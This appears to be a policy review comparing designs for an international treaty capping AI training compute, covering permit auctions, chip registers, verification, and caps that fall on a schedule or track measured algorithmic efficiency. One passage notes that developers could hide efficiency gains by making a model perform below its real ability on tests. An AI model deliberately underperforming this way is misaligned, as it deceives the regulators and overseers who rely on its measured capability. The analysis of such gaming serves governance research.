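Auctions also raise money, which Christoph would partly spend on auditors in countries that lack them. With a reserve, the body would sell fewer permits just when a surplus kept their price low. A country hiding its compute use could therefore create a false surplus that reduces the budget for catching it. A fixed contribution from each member would be a safer way to pay for audits.

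The treaty also has to divide the cut among countries. The EU divides it by auction share, which is simple but lets a country that under-reports pass most of the cut to others. The body could instead give each country its own threshold. A country with a fifth of the permits could bank 9, a fifth of 45, and would lose one permit from its next quota for each one it held above that. In the example, the dishonest country holds 19 and bears the whole cut of 10.

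That rule would need safeguards against companies moving permits between countries just before the count. It would also penalise a country whose companies saved permits for good reasons. It is still the better choice for rivals who do not trust each other's figures, because a false report would harm the country that made it.

### Verifying use

The count requires an independent check of how much compute each country uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a starting point. Countries would have 120 days to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

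A chip register gives an upper limit on compute use. At the rated speed the draft uses, one H100 can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a million can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁸. If the country that owns them declares 10²⁸, either its chips ran at a third of their capacity or the declaration is false. Because chips rarely run at full speed, we cannot tell which from the register alone.

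The treaty could treat every registered chip as fully used unless inspectors confirm that it was idle. Countries would then gain nothing by under-reporting the use of registered chips. But they would in effect need permits for the chips they own rather than the computing they do, and companies would object to paying for spare capacity.

Neither approach covers chips that a country refuses to register. *The Closing Window* predicts that military data centres will be especially difficult because governments may not admit inspectors. *An International Agreement* proposes that inspectors from the United States and China approve larger training runs on site, which would work only if both countries admitted them.

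### Acting in time

Over the EU's typical delay of about 20 months, algorithms that improve threefold a year become about six times as efficient.

Compute regulators could act sooner, because data centres can meter use continuously. If a regulator counted permits every three months, spent the next three months checking the figures, and then adjusted the following auctions, the delay would be about six months. Efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.7 in that time.

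Drafters would have to change the rate as well. Withdrawing 24% of the bank every quarter would remove two-thirds of it in a year, whereas a quarterly rate of 6.6% would remove 24%. The body should also subtract pending withdrawals from the bank, so that withdrawals do not overlap as the EU's do.

A faster count improves the reserve's response to a fall in demand, but not to better algorithms.

### Whether to release permits

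The EU releases allowances because a shortage could raise electricity and steel prices sharply. A shortage of compute permits would also hurt the hospitals, researchers and ordinary companies that use AI. But if the purpose of the cap is to limit what AI can do, a shortage of permits is not evidence that more computing is safe.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a reserve whose operators would decide on releases after reviewing the risks. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace it chose. It would review, perhaps every six months, how well society and AI developers were managing the risks. If progress seemed too fast, it might fill only half of each order and hold the remaining chips for at least six more months.

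This differs from the EU's design in who decides and in what it stores. Unlike a stored permit, a stored chip loses value as better ones appear. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a chip would lose about 15% of its value in six months. Sastry and colleagues suggest recovering some of the cost by letting people use the stored chips for graphics or low-risk AI in the meantime.

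They prefer this reserve in some respects to a plain yearly quota on chip production. A quota would make compute more expensive and discourage investment in new factories, whereas government purchases would keep that investment profitable. But they warn that the reserve would give its operators great power, and leave open whether anyone should have it.

An automatic release avoids giving officials that discretion, but it responds to the wrong measure. The simplest answer is to cancel every withheld permit, which in the first example would remove all 55 instead of 33. If negotiators want some protection against shortages, they could keep the stock of 22 and require a safety review before each release. Officials would then face political pressure, particularly when permits were expensive, but they would base their decision on the risk that the cap exists to limit.

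### Who may change the numbers

The EU has amended its reserve several times by majority vote. *An International Agreement* would allow quick changes but make them subject to veto. The head of its technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would endanger security. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could block approval.

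Under this arrangement, one country could stop a tighter limit from lasting. A withdrawal formula in the treaty would instead operate every year unless both countries agreed to change it. A country that came to regret the rule could not change it alone, but correcting a mistake in the rule would also require both countries to agree.

Drafters could let the technical body tighten the numbers on its own within a fixed range, say by raising the withdrawal rate from 24% to at most 36%, but require both countries' consent for any loosening. A country that feared the body would resist even this much delegation, though the fixed range would limit what it risked by agreeing.

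*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives an agency more freedom. The agency could even remove the ceiling on training runs if it had compelling evidence that developers could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The text sets no formula for adjusting the ceiling, so the agency would have to defend each new level.

### Whether the limit should fall over time

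The reserve does not respond to better algorithms, so another mechanism has to. According to Miotti's draft, dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and its summary says that the thresholds will have to fall. *The Closing Window* reaches the same conclusion for any limit that developers could comply with while training a catastrophically dangerous model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* is more cautious. It concerns thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny of a model, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, and advises regulators to review them at least every couple of months. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because smaller training runs reach the same capability, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies and universities would otherwise fall under rules meant for the largest developers. The threshold therefore needs to fall no faster than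 algorithms improve, and a slower fall may be enough if society learns to defend itself against a given capability.

The second reason matters less for a cap, because a university can fill in an unnecessary form, but a regulator cannot easily undo the training of a dangerous model. The point about society's defences still applies, so holding effective compute constant may be stricter than necessary.

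The AI Act already lets the European Commission change its compute threshold without a new law, in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". *Training Compute Thresholds* objects to adjusting for hardware efficiency, because cheaper chips let more people train a model of a given size but do not make that model more dangerous.

It also mentions thresholds that move automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. That threshold picks out models near the frontier, but it rises whenever someone trains a new largest model, so a cap set this way would permit the growth it was supposed to stop.

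### A cap that falls on a schedule

The simplest automatic adjustment is a yearly cut in the cap, written into the treaty. The table shows effective compute after three years, starting from 100, if companies use every permit in the year it is issued.

| Yearly change in the cap | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises 60-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 2,700 | 21,600,000 |
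| Falls by half | 100 | 338 | 2,700,000 |
| Falls by two-thirds | 30 | 100 | 800,000 |

The last column uses MIRI's 60-fold estimate, which no practical schedule could keep up with.

A schedule needs no yearly measurement, so companies cannot manipulate it once it is in force. Countries bargain over the rate beforehand, and one that wants faster growth has an incentive to argue that efficiency is improving slowly. If the chosen rate is wrong, the error compounds. For example, if the cap halves each year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows by 50% a year.

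The right rate also depends on how the cap changes research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and counts how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of different sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports a steep schedule. A weakness of the method is that researchers may be able to develop a technique with little compute but need large training runs to find out whether it is worth using.

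*An International Agreement* relies partly on setting its initial limit below the compute already used to train existing models. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If efficiency triples every year, developers could match that model within the limit after one year. The draft therefore also restricts research, and allows larger training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need a restriction like this to hold AI back for more than a few months.

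Under a steep schedule, companies would save permits for later years, when supply is tighter, and the reserve would treat their savings as a surplus. Fixed thresholds would also become too high as the cap fell. If the cap fell from 100 to 12.5 and the upper threshold stayed at 45, companies could bank more than three years' supply before the reserve withheld anything. Setting the threshold at 45% of the current cap fixes this, but makes the rule withdraw more of what companies have saved.

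The unused chips are harder to deal with. After three halvings, seven-eighths of the original capacity would be idle unless countries destroyed it. If the treaty collapsed, owners could switch those chips back on and run much better algorithms on them. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a similar warning about AI Futures Project's plan, that a race after a failed agreement could be faster and more dangerous than one with no agreement. The reviewer doubts that speed is the main risk and expects researchers to have learned more about controlling AI by then.

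A falling limit on single training runs would also soon reach a size that is hard to monitor. *An International Agreement* leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At full speed, such a group could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, half the draft's limit for one training run. If the limit fell by two-thirds a year, it would reach that amount in about eight months. The treaty body would then have to monitor smaller groups too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that inspectors would need to cover more compute as efficiency improves, and that automated AI research could speed this up.

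### A cap tied to measured efficiency

Indexing avoids having to guess the rate of progress in advance. The treaty body would measure how much more efficient algorithms had become since the first year and set

*cap = 100 ÷ measured efficiency gain.*

If the measurement were exact and immediate, effective compute would stay at 100.

A delay in the index does less damage than a persistent underestimate of efficiency gains. If efficiency triples every year and the index is always a year behind, effective compute rises to 300 and then stays there. But if the body measures a doubling each year when efficiency actually triples, effective compute grows by 50% a year without limit, as it does under a schedule that is too slow.

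Underestimates are likely because there is no single efficiency gain to measure. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the measured gain depends on the difficulty of the test. On an easy test, an old method can reach the target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. On a hard test, better algorithms seem to explain almost all the improvement. The negotiators' choice of test would therefore determine the future cap.

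*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to estimate progress. The first measures the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability, and its result can be used directly in the formula. The second measures how much capability scores rise at a fixed compute budget, and the body would have to convert that rise into a saving of compute before using it.

A cap would also hide gains from the methods that work best in the largest training runs, because it would stop those runs. The body could measure progress only in the models that the treaty allowed. *An International Agreement* would provide useful evidence about these models, because it would require developers to submit code, data and an estimate of compute before any training run above 10²² FLOP.

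Developers would have strong reasons to distort the index. Suppose a company that receives 10 of the 100 permits discovers how to double efficiency. If it publishes the method, the cap halves and the company gains nothing, because it then gets 5 permits, which allow it to do only what 10 did before. If it keeps the method secret and the index does not change, its 10 permits allow it to do what would have taken 20.

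*Training Compute Thresholds* notes that developers could hide such a gain by choosing tests on which their models look weak, or by making a model perform below its real ability. Effective compute is also hard for outsiders to check and impossible to measure before training. For these reasons, the paper recommends against using it in regulation for now, although companies can use it internally.

*Plan A by AI 2040* includes a measure that would help, called Total Research Transparency. AI companies would have to publish their core algorithms, so a discovery would no longer give them a private advantage. Regulators could also test the published methods. But every developer, including any secret project, would learn the most efficient techniques at once, and the reviewer is unsure whether governments could suppress such projects.

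Indexing has one advantage over a schedule. If developers could not hide improvements in algorithmic efficiency, they would gain little from making them, since each one would lower the cap. They might shift their research towards reliability or safety. Under a schedule, developers would still have an incentive to save compute, and it would grow as permits became scarcer.

The two methods work better together. The treaty could set a minimum yearly fall and let the index lower the cap further, but never raise it above the schedule. Suppose efficiency triples each year and companies hide enough of the gain that the index shows only a 1.5-fold increase. An index alone would let effective compute double every year. If the schedule required the cap to at least halve each year, effective compute would grow by 50%. An index that overstated efficiency gains could make the cap much too tight, so the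 treaty would still need a way for members to correct it by agreement.
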